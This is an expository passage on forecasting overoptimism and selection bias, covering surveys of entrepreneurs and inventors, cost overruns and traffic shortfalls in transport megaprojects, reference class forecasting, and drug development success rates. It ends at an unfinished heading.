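In the survival figures that Cooper and colleagues collected, at least half of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Measured against those figures, the owners' average forecast of an 81% chance of success would be at least 30 percentage points too high, but that comparison counts an owner who sells at a profit as a failure. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a later study in which about half of new firms closed within four years, and the owners considered about two-thirds of those closures unsuccessful. On those figures, about a third of firms fail within four years, and the forecast is about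 14 points too high. The true gap is uncertain, because more firms fail later and the survey let owners decide what success meant.

The survey cannot show that optimism led anyone to start a business. The median owner had already been in business for a year, and people tend to rate a choice more highly once they have made it. Cooper and colleagues thought this was a likely explanation for the high odds of success that owners gave themselves. The survey also left out people who had considered starting a business and decided against it, so it could not compare entrants with non-entrants.

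### Founders compared with everyone else

Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2005), in *I think I can, I think I can*, made that comparison with a 2001 survey of more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. It asked whether they had the knowledge, skill and experience to start a business. Of those who were starting or running one, 81% said yes, compared with 32% of everyone else. After allowing for age, income, education and other answers, people who said yes were 5.6 percentage points more likely to be starting a business, and no other factor in the analysis had as large an effect. Only 6% of the whole sample were starting one.

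Koellinger and colleagues doubt that founders said yes only because they had the skills. The share of people who said yes ranged from 11% in Japan to about 55% in Hungary and Argentina, which is hard to attribute to real differences in ability. Answers had little to do with education. People just starting a business were also more confident than owners with more than three and a half years' experience.

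Each of these facts has another possible explanation too. People in different countries may have had different businesses in mind, and opening a market stall takes less skill than opening a factory. Experienced owners may have learned how much there is to know. The survey also reached founders after they had started, so starting may have made some of them confident.

Dawson and colleagues avoided this last problem by measuring optimism years in advance. They used a British survey that questioned the same people every year from 1991 to 2008. Each year people said whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and a year later they said how their finances had changed. By this measure, an optimist is someone who keeps expecting improvements that do not come. The researchers averaged each person's errors over their years as an employee, leaving out the year before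 any move into business because the person's job might already have been in trouble.

The 618 employees who later started businesses were more optimistic than the 7,367 who did not, but only by an eighth of a standard deviation. If optimism follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen future owner would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 54% of the time. The true difference in temperament is probably larger, because a few years of forecasts measure temperament imprecisely. The gap appeared in the lower three-quarters of the two groups, so a smaller share of future owners were pessimists, but the most optimistic quarters did not clearly differ.

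Among people who started a business, each extra standard deviation of optimism went with £283 less income a month, about a fifth of the average, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about £560. Among those who remained employees, the optimists later earned slightly more. Dawson and colleagues attribute this to luck, since someone who has had a few unexpectedly bad years looks like an optimist and then tends to recover. The same recovery should have raised the incomes of optimistic owners, so optimism may lower owners' incomes by more than estimated.

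These results fit de Meza and Southey's account, in which optimists leave their jobs for businesses that a realist would turn down. Dawson and colleagues found that people who were too optimistic about their finances were also more likely to divorce and to smoke heavily, which suggests that such optimism is a lasting trait. But the earnings figures alone cannot show that optimists chose worse businesses, because optimists may have run similar businesses less well.

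### Forecasts compared with results

Landier and Thesmar (2006), in *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, checked French founders' forecasts for their own firms by matching surveys of people who had started or taken over a firm in 1994 or 1998 with the firms' tax accounts. They counted a founder as too optimistic if she expected the firm to develop but it closed or its sales grew by less than 3% over two years.

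Founders of new firms were more overoptimistic than people who had taken over existing ones. Founders who had a new idea, a good education or a previous business were also more overoptimistic, while those with experience in the industry were less so. Landier and Thesmar think the main cause is selection, which they compare to the winner's curse.

An example shows why education and experience could have these effects. Suppose a business has a 50% chance of earning $200,000 and otherwise earns nothing, and people's estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. Someone with a $100,000 job starts the business only if her estimate is above 50%, so founders who gave up such jobs put the chance at 65% on average. Someone with a $140,000 job needs an estimate above 70%, and founders who gave up those jobs average 75%. They overestimate more, although they are no more optimistic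 by nature. Experience reduces the overestimate because it narrows the spread of estimates. If estimates run only from 40% to 60%, founders who gave up $100,000 jobs put the chance at 55% on average, instead of 65%.

The French pattern fits this account of selection on error, but education may also make people confident for other reasons. Serial founders fit sorting by disposition better, since those who try again may be the ones who blame their failures on bad luck.

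Founders of new firms were still more prone to overestimate three years later, though less so than at first, while graduates of France's elite colleges no longer were. The correlation between a founder's first error and her error three years later was only 0.14, so most of the difference between founders' errors came from luck or from misjudgments that did not last.

Hebert (2021), in *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship*, used later rounds of the same survey, with more than 200,000 founders, and found that 21% had been too optimistic and 36% too pessimistic. The American survey asked different questions, so the two results may not conflict. Only 39% of the French founders expected their firm to develop, so more of them could be pleasantly surprised than disappointed. A founder can also have modest expectations for next year's growth and still overestimate the chance that her firm will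 ever pay better than a job.

Hebert found that founders who had been too optimistic tended to lower their forecasts and became less likely to repeat the error. Part of this may be luck, because a founder whose firm has an unusually bad year will usually come closer to her forecast the next time even if she has learned nothing. A few surveys per founder are not enough to rule this out. Founders who made errors in either direction were also less likely to keep their firms going for five years, so some poor forecasters left before they could learn, and those who do learn have already decided to start a firm.

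### Inventors who asked for advice

An inventor can have an idea assessed before she spends much on it. The Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, assessed more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000. In 1995 it charged about US$185. The average inventor had spent about C$6,600 on the idea by the time it was assessed. An analyst rated each idea on 37 criteria and then judged its overall prospects.

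Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared the analysts' forecasts for 559 ideas with the outcomes. The analysts ranked the ideas well: the ones they rated higher were more likely to reach the market. But their forecasts were too high overall and too extreme. Åstebro and Koehler suggest that the analysts focused on the details of each idea and gave too little weight to how rarely inventions succeed. An inventor with a poor rating therefore had good reason to think her idea was worse than most, but less reason to trust the exact odds. The analysts had no stake in the inventions, so people can overestimate a venture's chances without having chosen to take part in it.

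*Inventor perseverance after being told to quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money after the centre had advised them to stop. According to Dawson and colleagues, the same study found that inventors were more optimistic than the general public and overrated their performance on a knowledge test by more than the public did. If those who carried on had the most faith in their ideas, the advice reduced the number of bad projects but left the remaining ones with the most optimistic inventors.

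Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, calculated what inventors earned. Of 1,091 inventions, 75 reached the market, and 60% of those lost money, so only about 30 (just under 3% of all the inventions) avoided a loss. But six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, which is more than safe assets pay but less than the long-run return on risky securities or early-stage venture capital.

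That average depends heavily on six inventions. Chance could easily have produced three or ten such successes instead, so we cannot tell from the record whether inventors as a group were too optimistic. An individual inventor had one idea, with roughly a 97% chance of not making money from it, and could not spread her money over all 1,091.

### Other reasons to accept poor odds

Some people may know the odds of inventing or starting a business and like them. Inventing resembles a lottery, with many small losses and a few very large gains, and owning a business does too, to a lesser degree. In Dawson and colleagues' data, owners earned less than employees at the lower end of the income scale, but the top tenth of owners earned more than the top tenth of employees. They also cite experimental evidence that some people prefer such skewed payoffs, and a study in which people who took more financial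 risks were more likely to start businesses and earned less from them.

However, Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) compared countries in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* and found that lottery sales and measures of risk tolerance explained little of the difference in how many people start businesses. The best predictor was the share of people who believed they were able to start one. National averages are weak evidence about individuals, but a taste for long shots also does not readily explain why people who misjudge their household finances earn less as owners.

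A founder may also start a business because she can quit if it fails. Suppose a woman leaves a $60,000 job to try a business for a year and earns $20,000. There is a 10% chance that the business will then pay her $160,000 a year for the next nine years. If it won't, she goes back to her job. Trying costs her $40,000 in lost pay, and the chance of success is worth $90,000 (10% of nine years at an extra $100,000). She is right to try, although nine in ten people like her will fail and end up poorer than if they had stayed in their jobs. Even if she thought the chance of success was only 5%, she would still be right to try, because that chance would be worth $45,000.

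The option to quit explains why people start businesses better than it explains why they stay. Landier and Thesmar cite an estimate that after ten years in business the median owner earned 35% less than she could have expected in a job. An owner who meant to test an idea and then go back would have returned to a job long before then. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* notes that owners persist for long periods despite low returns. The inventors who kept spending after unfavorable advice also made little use of the option to quit.

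Owners may stay because they enjoy being their own boss. About half of the French founders gave independence as a reason for starting. But Landier and Thesmar cite calculations that the enjoyment would have to be worth about one and a half times the average owner's annual income to make up for the low and risky returns. They find this implausible and suspect that much of the supposed enjoyment is a false expectation of profit. The returns may be higher than they look, since some owners under-report their income to avoid tax. Independence could explain why optimists earn less than other owners only if optimists valued it more. The French data offer weak evidence of this, since founders who wanted independence were slightly more overoptimistic than others in 1994, but not detectably so in 1998.

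A different objection is that owners who rank themselves above their peers may be rational. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, 68% thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. The economists Benoît and Dubra proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that nearly everyone in a group can rationally believe they are probably in the top half. Suppose 50 of 100 shopkeepers are good at their work and 50 are bad. In the first year, 20 of the bad ones lose a major customer and none of the good ones do. That leaves 80 shopkeepers without a setback, of whom 50 are good. Each of the 80 has a 62.5% chance of being in the better half, so 80% of the group can correctly say that they are probably in that half.

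The proof can account for the ranking but not for every kind of overestimate. Rational beliefs must average out to the actual rate, which is 50% if eighty shopkeepers have a 62.5% chance and twenty have none. Likewise, if the owners surveyed by Cooper and colleagues had judged correctly, the average odds they gave their own firms would have matched the average they gave similar firms, but the two differed by 22 percentage points. Some owners may have been thinking of competitors that had already closed, which would justify part of the gap, but the proof does not explain the rest.

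### When overconfident founders help others

Other people may benefit when founders are too optimistic. Bernardo and Welch (2001), as summarised by Koellinger and colleagues, start from the fact that people copy one another. Suppose farmers choose in turn between wheat and barley, and each has a private hint, right 70% of the time, about which will grow better. If the first two follow their hints and plant wheat, a third whose hint favours barley should still plant wheat, because two hints outweigh one. Every later farmer should do the same, whatever their own hints, so their choices reveal nothing new.

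An overconfident third farmer trusts her own hint and plants barley. She will be right only 30% of the time, but everyone after her can infer her hint from her choice. Bernardo and Welch show that groups with some overconfident members can therefore have an evolutionary advantage over groups with none. The group benefits only if others are willing to learn from her, so a group in which everyone was overconfident would lose much of the advantage.

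Howes and colleagues study a different benefit, which is that optimists keep trying for longer. In their model, each founder pays a steady cost, c, to search for ideas. The value of what she is working on rises and falls at random with volatility σ, and is as likely to get worse as better. She can stop at any time and use the best idea she has found so far. But each founder believes that her own project is special and tends to improve at a rate μ. She stops when her current idea has fallen too far below her best one. The founders in the model also care about how they rank against others. Without that concern, the drop that makes a founder stop is

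d = σ² × ln(c / (c − μ)) / (2μ),

which approaches σ² / (2c) as her optimism approaches zero. The average value of the best idea equals d, and the average search lasts for d² / σ². The table sets the value of a realist's best idea at $100,000 on average.

| Improvement the founder expects, as a share of search costs | Average value of best idea | Average cost of search | Founder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
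| None (realist) | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $139,000 | $96,000 | $43,000 |
| 80% | $201,000 | $202,000 | −$1,000 |

Howes and colleagues conclude that optimism raises output, meaning the value of what founders discover, but also increases inequality, because the most successful founders gain most. The table shows that optimism also leaves the average founder poorer after paying for the search. In the second row, an optimist's discoveries are worth $39,000 more than a realist's but cost $46,000 more to find. Society benefits overall only if other people gain more than $7,000 from each founder's extra discoveries, for example by copying them. The model does not include such gains, so the case for optimism depends on other evidence of them.

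That evidence is mixed. Dawson and colleagues cite research showing that most new businesses start small, stay small and do not innovate, so they give others little to copy. Only 22% of the French founders who set up companies, and 9% of those who did not, said a new idea was a main reason for starting. But the founders who gave this reason were more overoptimistic than the rest, so optimism may be most common where a discovery is most likely to help other people.

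Optimists can also raise costs for others. In a model by Dell'Era, Opromolla and Santos-Pinto (2018), optimism leads people to start businesses when they would be more useful as employees, and the extra firms push up the price of labour and other inputs. With figures chosen to match American manufacturing, the model can account for the low average returns to owning a business. It leaves out anything others might learn from the extra firms, so it describes the harms of optimism better than the benefits.

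Both sides of this argument assume that a founder who is wrong bears most of the loss herself, which is roughly true for small businesses. The median owner in Cooper and colleagues' survey had started with a little over $20,000 and worked at least 60 hours a week. Lenders can protect themselves by offering short-term credit, which lets a bank step in early if the firm does badly, and Landier and Thesmar found that more optimistic founders relied more on it. Everyone else can ignore the firms that fail and still copy what worked elsewhere.

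The argument is much weaker if a failure can seriously harm people who never invested, as a catastrophe caused by AI would. In the second row of the table, optimists search for nearly twice as long as realists, so if each month of searching posed the same small danger to outsiders, optimists would expose them to nearly twice as much danger.

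## Cost overruns in transport megaprojects

When a government overrates a new railway, taxpayers cover the loss, whereas a founder who overrates her business loses mostly her own money. The politicians who approved the railway may also have left office before it opens. Transport megaprojects leave useful records, because decision-makers usually see a forecast of cost and traffic before approving them.

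Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of planning, has spent more than twenty years collecting these records. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 projects in 20 countries. It used the estimate available when decision-makers chose to build, and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation.

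| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Projects with traffic data | Average traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 | 25 | 51% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 | Counted with roads | Counted with roads |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 | 183 | 10% higher |

The rail traffic figure excludes two German projects that attracted about twice as many passengers as forecast. With them included, the average shortfall is 39.5%. Excluding them is questionable if we want to know whether a few successes make up for many failures.

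Road traffic forecasts were often wrong, but they were too low about as often as too high. Some of the largest errors came from Danish forecasters who were too pessimistic. They treated the fall in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s as permanent, and their average error rose from 3% to 55% when traffic recovered.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, later extended the data to 2,062 public projects of eight types, including dams and power plants. Average overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Rail projects cost an average of 40% more than estimated and carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast. Only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits, and in 80% of these, extra benefits did not make up for the overrun. Flyvbjerg and Bester also found that gains from the successful minority could not cover the losses on the rest, whereas a handful of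 inventions did so for the Canadian inventors. This makes it harder to defend these projects as sensible long shots. But the researchers usually measured benefits in the first year, so they would miss later gains on a railway whose passenger numbers grew slowly.

### The case against honest error

Flyvbjerg (2009) argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that honest mistakes cannot explain this record. If forecasters simply had poor methods or could not foresee problems underground, their errors should be split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates. The errors should also shrink as methods improve, but overruns did not fall over the 70 years of cost data.

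He also doubts that optimism is the main cause, because although beginners might be too hopeful, a whole profession should learn from decades of disappointing results. The remaining explanation is deliberate misrepresentation. Projects compete for limited public money, and a promoter who understates costs and overstates benefits is more likely to get it.

Interviews show that some forecasts are deliberately misleading. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that American planners, engineers and economists told Martin Wachs, in case after case, that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. In a British study by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi, a local planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. These admissions are good evidence that deception happens, but they don't reliably show how often,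 because the samples were small and Wachs himself called most of his evidence circumstantial.

Flyvbjerg also concludes that governments choose the projects that will disappoint them most, which he calls the survival of the un-fittest. He reasons that, other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those whose promoters have understated costs and overstated benefits the most. One of his examples is the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. Its private owner, Eurotunnel, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast.

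Flyvbjerg has changed his explanation of cost overruns, although the pattern in his data has stayed the same. In 2002 he and his colleagues rejected optimism as a primary cause. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, give optimism and deception equal weight. They cite an experiment in which students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted, and a study of 44 pioneering chemical plants that cost their private owners more than twice the initial estimates. These companies had no voters to mislead, though their managers may have misled head office. By 2021 Flyvbjerg and Bester were telling the head of a rail company that the root cause of his overrun was optimism, unless he had misrepresented the figures on purpose. Both optimism and deception would make underestimates more common than overestimates,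 so the overruns alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Eliasson and Fosgerau's reply

They are also consistent with forecasters being neither optimistic nor dishonest. Suppose a city is choosing between three railway routes that would each cost $1 billion and bring the same benefits. Its engineers make honest estimates, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $250 million. The city picks the route with the lowest estimate. That estimate is too low unless all three are too high, which happens one time in eight. It averages about $790 million, so the city spends about 27% more than planned. In this invented example, the share of projects that overrun (88%) and the average overrun are both close to the 86% and 28% in Flyvbjerg's data.

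Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this result. Each candidate project has a true payoff, X, which nobody knows until someone builds it. The forecast is

Y = f(X, ε),

where ε is a random error. Forecasts are unbiased across all the candidates, so Y − X averages zero. A project goes ahead if

g(Y − c, δ) ≥ 0,

where c is the required payoff and δ stands for everything else that influences the decision, such as politics. A higher forecast makes approval more likely but need not guarantee it. In the simplest case, a project goes ahead whenever Y is at least c. The result is the optimizer's curse with many winners instead of one, and it would apply equally to a drug company choosing which compounds to develop.

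Eliasson and Fosgerau state four propositions:

1. Forecasts for the projects that go ahead are too high on average.
2. A stricter threshold makes this overestimate larger.
3. Among the projects that go ahead, those with higher true payoffs have smaller overestimates, provided the error is simply added to the true payoff.
4. The projects that go ahead are better on average than the whole pool of candidates, provided better projects tend to get better forecasts. This advantage grows as the threshold rises.

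Suppose, for example, that the candidates' true net benefits average zero, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Forecast errors have the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve.

| Required forecast ($ million) | Share of projects that pass | Average forecast of those that pass ($ million) | Their average true value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 11 |
| 20 | 24% | 37 | 18 |
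| 40 | 8% | 53 | 26 |

The chosen projects deliver only half of their forecast benefit, and the shortfall grows as the government becomes more selective, though the projects it chooses also get better. The third proposition follows because worse projects need larger overestimates to pass the test. With a threshold of $20 million, a worthless project passes only if its forecast is at least $20 million too high, and the average overestimate among those that pass is $31 million. A project worth $40 million can pass even if its forecast is $20 million too low, so the average overestimate among those that pass is only $6 million.

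The second proposition is not always true, however. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are worth nothing and ten are worth $100 million, and each forecast is equally likely to be $10 million too high or too low. A threshold of $5 million admits 45 worthless projects and all ten good ones, with an average overestimate of about $8 million. A threshold of $50 million admits only the good ones, whose errors cancel out. Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof does not account for how a stricter threshold changes the mix of projects. For a similar reason, a higher threshold does not always improve the choice of projects. If a few forecasts are far too high, a very high threshold may admit mostly those projects. Both claims hold when payoffs and errors follow bell curves, and the other results do not depend on either claim.

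Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest using the third proposition as a test of their model, because it requires data only on finished projects. If overestimates did not fall as true payoffs rose, that could count against the model. But the test could not rule out lying, because promoters who exaggerate just enough to get approval would exaggerate most for weak projects, producing the same pattern.

### How large could the effect be?

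Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated the size of the bias using 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated each proposal's listed costs and benefits as correct, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. They raised the standard deviation of the errors from zero to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, and ran the simulation 20 times at each step. A standard deviation of 0.3 means that forecasts typically miss by about 30%.

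The average overrun rose roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the errors, from about 15% at 0.3 to about 30% at 0.5, and benefits were overestimated by similar amounts. Stronger competition made the bias larger. When the list was copied until it had 4,610 proposals and 10% of them were selected, errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 produced an overrun of almost 40% and overstated benefits by almost 30%. The bias also grew when the proposals were more alike. Because the listed figures are themselves forecasts, they probably vary more than the true values, in which case the simulation understates the bias.

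Selection on error could therefore explain much of the overrun on roads. Road overruns have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, and the simulated average of 15% is not far from the observed 20%. Rail overruns are harder to explain. Their standard deviation is 38 points, and selection would produce an average near 45% only if governments rejected at least nine proposals for every one they built. They may do so if we count the ideas that planners drop before anyone publishes a forecast. This comparison is rough because the spread of overruns among finished projects differs from the spread of errors among all candidates.

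The explanation also requires forecasts to influence decisions. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite studies that found little or no link between a project's benefit-cost ratio and whether governments chose it. They reply that cost by itself almost always matters, because money is scarce.

Their simulation also weakens Flyvbjerg's claim that the worst projects survive. Even with large errors, the chosen projects had a much higher average ratio of benefits to costs than the full list. For the worst projects to win, their promoters would have to exaggerate more than others do. A promoter who claims that a project worth $60 million is worth $150 million will beat an honest rival whose project is worth $120 million, but if both exaggerate by the same amount, the better project still wins.

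### What the reply leaves open

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Lopsided errors do not prove deception, because honest forecasts can also produce them. But the interviews with planners are still evidence of deception, and Eliasson and Fosgerau's model does not contradict them.

The lack of improvement over 70 years does not prove deception either. In the example of the three routes, the engineers' estimates are right on average, so the engineers would find no bias if they could check every estimate. The bias appears only among the routes the city builds, the only ones whose final cost anyone learns. Still, finance ministries could have noticed that chosen projects kept overrunning and budgeted more for them, and selection alone does not explain why so few did.

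Lying and selection could each explain why rail has larger cost overruns than road. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest the cause is that American cities compete for rail grants, while a formula distributes most highway money. Competition gives cities a reason to lie, but it also makes selection stricter, which would enlarge the overruns of honest cities too. Both explanations predict that traffic forecasts will be too high. Road forecasts were slightly too low, which is hard for either to explain. Flyvbjerg responds that politics plays a smaller part in road forecasts. Someone who favours selection could reply that traffic forecasts matter less when a formula decides the budget.

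Flyvbjerg and Bester now acknowledge that choosing projects that look favourable would produce a bias even if the estimates were "honest and balanced". They still conclude that the main problem is bias and not error, but they don't estimate how much selection contributes. A good estimate would require the true costs of rejected projects, which nobody can observe.

The distinction matters for the remedies Flyvbjerg and Bester propose, which include rewarding accurate forecasters and punishing inaccurate ones. They note that the first court cases over such forecasts ended in 2015 and concerned toll tunnels in Sydney and Brisbane. Penalties make sense where there is evidence of deliberate deceit, but a court that treated an overrun as proof of deceit would punish honest forecasters. In the example of the three routes, it would punish the engineer of the chosen route seven times out of eight.

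### Following estimates over time

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate we compare with the final cost. Promoters object that Flyvbjerg uses early estimates, made before engineers have settled the design. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites a similar point by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who stress that planners change projects on purpose, so final costs will differ from early estimates. For example, Los Angeles improved a light-rail line by spending extra money on safer crossings and new fences.

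Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reply that the estimate available at the time of the decision is the one that matters, because later estimates could not have informed it. They add that promoters sometimes leave out safety and environmental costs until it is too late to stop. This is a good defence when there is a clear moment of decision, but often there isn't one. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say that Joe Cahill, the state premier, had work on the Sydney Opera House started before the drawings were ready so that no successor could cancel it. The budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the final cost was 102 million.

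Eliasson followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in a national investment plan. The plan covers twelve years, and the government revises it every four. Projects are supposed to pass three decision points before construction, and the government can drop them at any of these, but each revision usually drops a few projects at most, and often none. One sample has 292 projects that appeared in at least two plans from 2010 to 2022. A second, which partly overlaps the first, has 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022.

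| Period | Average cost increase | Typical project |
|---|---|---|
| From first inclusion in a plan until ready to start | Almost 60% | Half rose by 20% or less |
| From the final go-ahead to completion | 4% | Median of 1% |

The figures are adjusted for construction prices, which have risen faster than general inflation. The same planning system appears to underestimate costs badly or to estimate them almost correctly, depending on the starting point. Most of the early increase came from a minority of projects whose costs rose enormously, while the most common change was close to zero. Flyvbjerg's data also contain a few extreme overruns, and *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports that such extremes do not result from combining different data sources.

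The Swedish pattern is what selection on error would produce if the government really chooses projects when they enter the plan. Projects whose costs are underestimated are more likely to get in, and their costs then rise as engineers learn more. Final estimates are still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, but their errors nearly cancel out because the government rejects almost nothing at that stage, so low estimates are not favoured.

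Early exaggeration could produce the same pattern, since promoters have less reason to lie once a project is safe. Eliasson thinks the Swedish Transport Administration has no particular reason to understate costs, because its total budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. He works there as well as at a university, so he is not disinterested. He accepts that outside promoters have a reason to understate costs, and that the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

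Even when the original estimate was sound, costs can also rise because everyone knows that the project will go ahead. Landowners and local councils can demand expensive extras in return for their cooperation, and managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design. The Swedish data cannot separate these causes, partly because planning documents rarely record how much each change to a project cost.

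Eliasson recommends investigating more projects than the government can afford and cancelling the weaker ones once their costs are clearer. This should help whether the early estimates are mistaken, optimistic or dishonest. It might also make the overrun statistics look worse, even though the government would be choosing better projects. If the government used its final estimates to choose between projects, it would tend to pick those whose costs it had underestimated, and the average overrun after the go-ahead would probably rise above 4%.

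### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's best-known remedy is reference class forecasting, which uses the results of similar past projects to correct the forecast for a new one. Planners find a set of comparable projects, work out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and place the new project within that range. They do not try to predict which particular problems will arise.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the idea with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to take 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

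For British rail projects, the correction depends on how much risk the funder will accept. A funder who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun should add 40% to the initial estimate, and one who accepts only a 10% chance should add 68%. These additions, known as uplifts, come to £1.6 billion and £2.7 billion on a railway estimated at £4 billion. Planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and Britain and Denmark later made it compulsory for some projects.

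Some evidence suggests that the method improves budgets. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that overruns fell after Britain adopted it. He also cites research by Odeck and colleagues on Norwegian projects, where outside checks of the initial estimates greatly reduced overruns. But a larger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. A railway that costs £1.4 billion is 40% over a budget of £1 billion but exactly on a budget of £1.4 billion.

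A generous budget may even raise the cost. Eliasson finds that project managers tend to treat the estimate as an amount they may spend, so they have little reason to look for savings. Some planners have argued that low estimates keep contractors thrifty. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues answer that false figures lead governments to choose the wrong projects, which wastes more money than the thrift saves.

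A uniform uplift does not solve that problem, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose three rail lines have forecast benefits of 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 times their costs, and the government will build two. Adding 40% to every cost lowers the ratios to about 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1, so the government still picks the same two lines. With a fixed budget, it may be able to afford only one, but it will still start from the top of the same list. The uplift improves the government's estimate of what it will spend but doesn't help it choose which line to build. If the government approves every project above a fixed ratio, the uplift has the same effect as raising that ratio.

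Applying different uplifts to different types of project can change which project planners choose. Suppose a railway has a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 and a road has one of 1.4. If we correct each for the average overrun in Flyvbjerg's original data, the railway falls to about 1.03 and the road to 1.16, so the road looks better. The guidance that *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes sets uplifts of 3–44% for standard civil engineering and 6–66% for non-standard work. But even a correct average for each type cannot identify the few projects whose costs will far exceed the forecast. To identify those, planners need better information about individual projects, or at least a correction that depends on how reliable each estimate is, as Smith and Winkler's does.

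Uplifts also work less well against lying than against optimism, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can lower her own figure to compensate. Flyvbjerg therefore also wants independent reviews, and private investors who put up at least a third of the money without a government guarantee. Investors with their own money at stake have good reason to check a forecast, but Eurotunnel's shareholders still bought into a project whose forecasts proved too optimistic.

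The method is hardest to use when nobody has built anything similar. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes this difficulty for fusion, which has no past power plants to learn from. Britain's fusion programme, STEP, therefore combines results from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. This is probably better than relying on the designers' estimates alone. But somebody has to decide which of these projects a fusion plant most resembles, and an optimist is likely to choose the ones that went well.

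## Drug development: forecasts, trial results and decisions to continue

A drug company can pay for better information about a drug in stages and stop after any of them. Eliasson recommends something similar for railways, where governments usually learn the cost only by building. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) describes the stages of drug development. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to a small group, typically fewer than 30 people, mainly to check that it is safe. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they test it on as many as several thousand. If phase 3 goes well, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell the drug.

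*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 9,704 development programmes between 2011 and 2020. In that analysis, 52% of programmes in phase 1 moved to phase 2, 29% of those in phase 2 moved to phase 3, and 58% of those in phase 3 led to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91% of the applications, so a drug entering phase 1 had a 7.9% chance of reaching the market. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that this chance averaged 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 8% to 23% across companies. Their figure is higher partly because it leaves out small biotech companies and counts each drug once, however many diseases the company tries it on.

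### Failure rates and optimism

A company can expect most of its drugs to fail and still be right to test them. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success*, give the usual formula for a drug's expected value, which is roughly

chance of success × value of success − cost.

Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of $15 million for a phase 1 trial, $24 million for phase 2 and $86 million for phase 3, in dollars of the year 2000. At the success rates above, a company would spend on average only about $40 million on trials for each drug that enters phase 1, because most drugs drop out before phase 3. With a 7.9% chance of approval, the company breaks even if an approved drug is worth about $510 million. A company that correctly expects an approved drug to be worth $800 million should go ahead, although about 92 of every 100 such drugs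 will fail. The calculation leaves out the costs of laboratory research and of waiting years for income. Including them would raise the break-even value but not change the argument.

A low failure rate could be a bad sign. A company that tested only drugs that were almost certain to work would rarely fail, but it would abandon many others worth trying. To find out whether drug developers are too optimistic, we need to know what they expected.

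### What researchers expected and what they found

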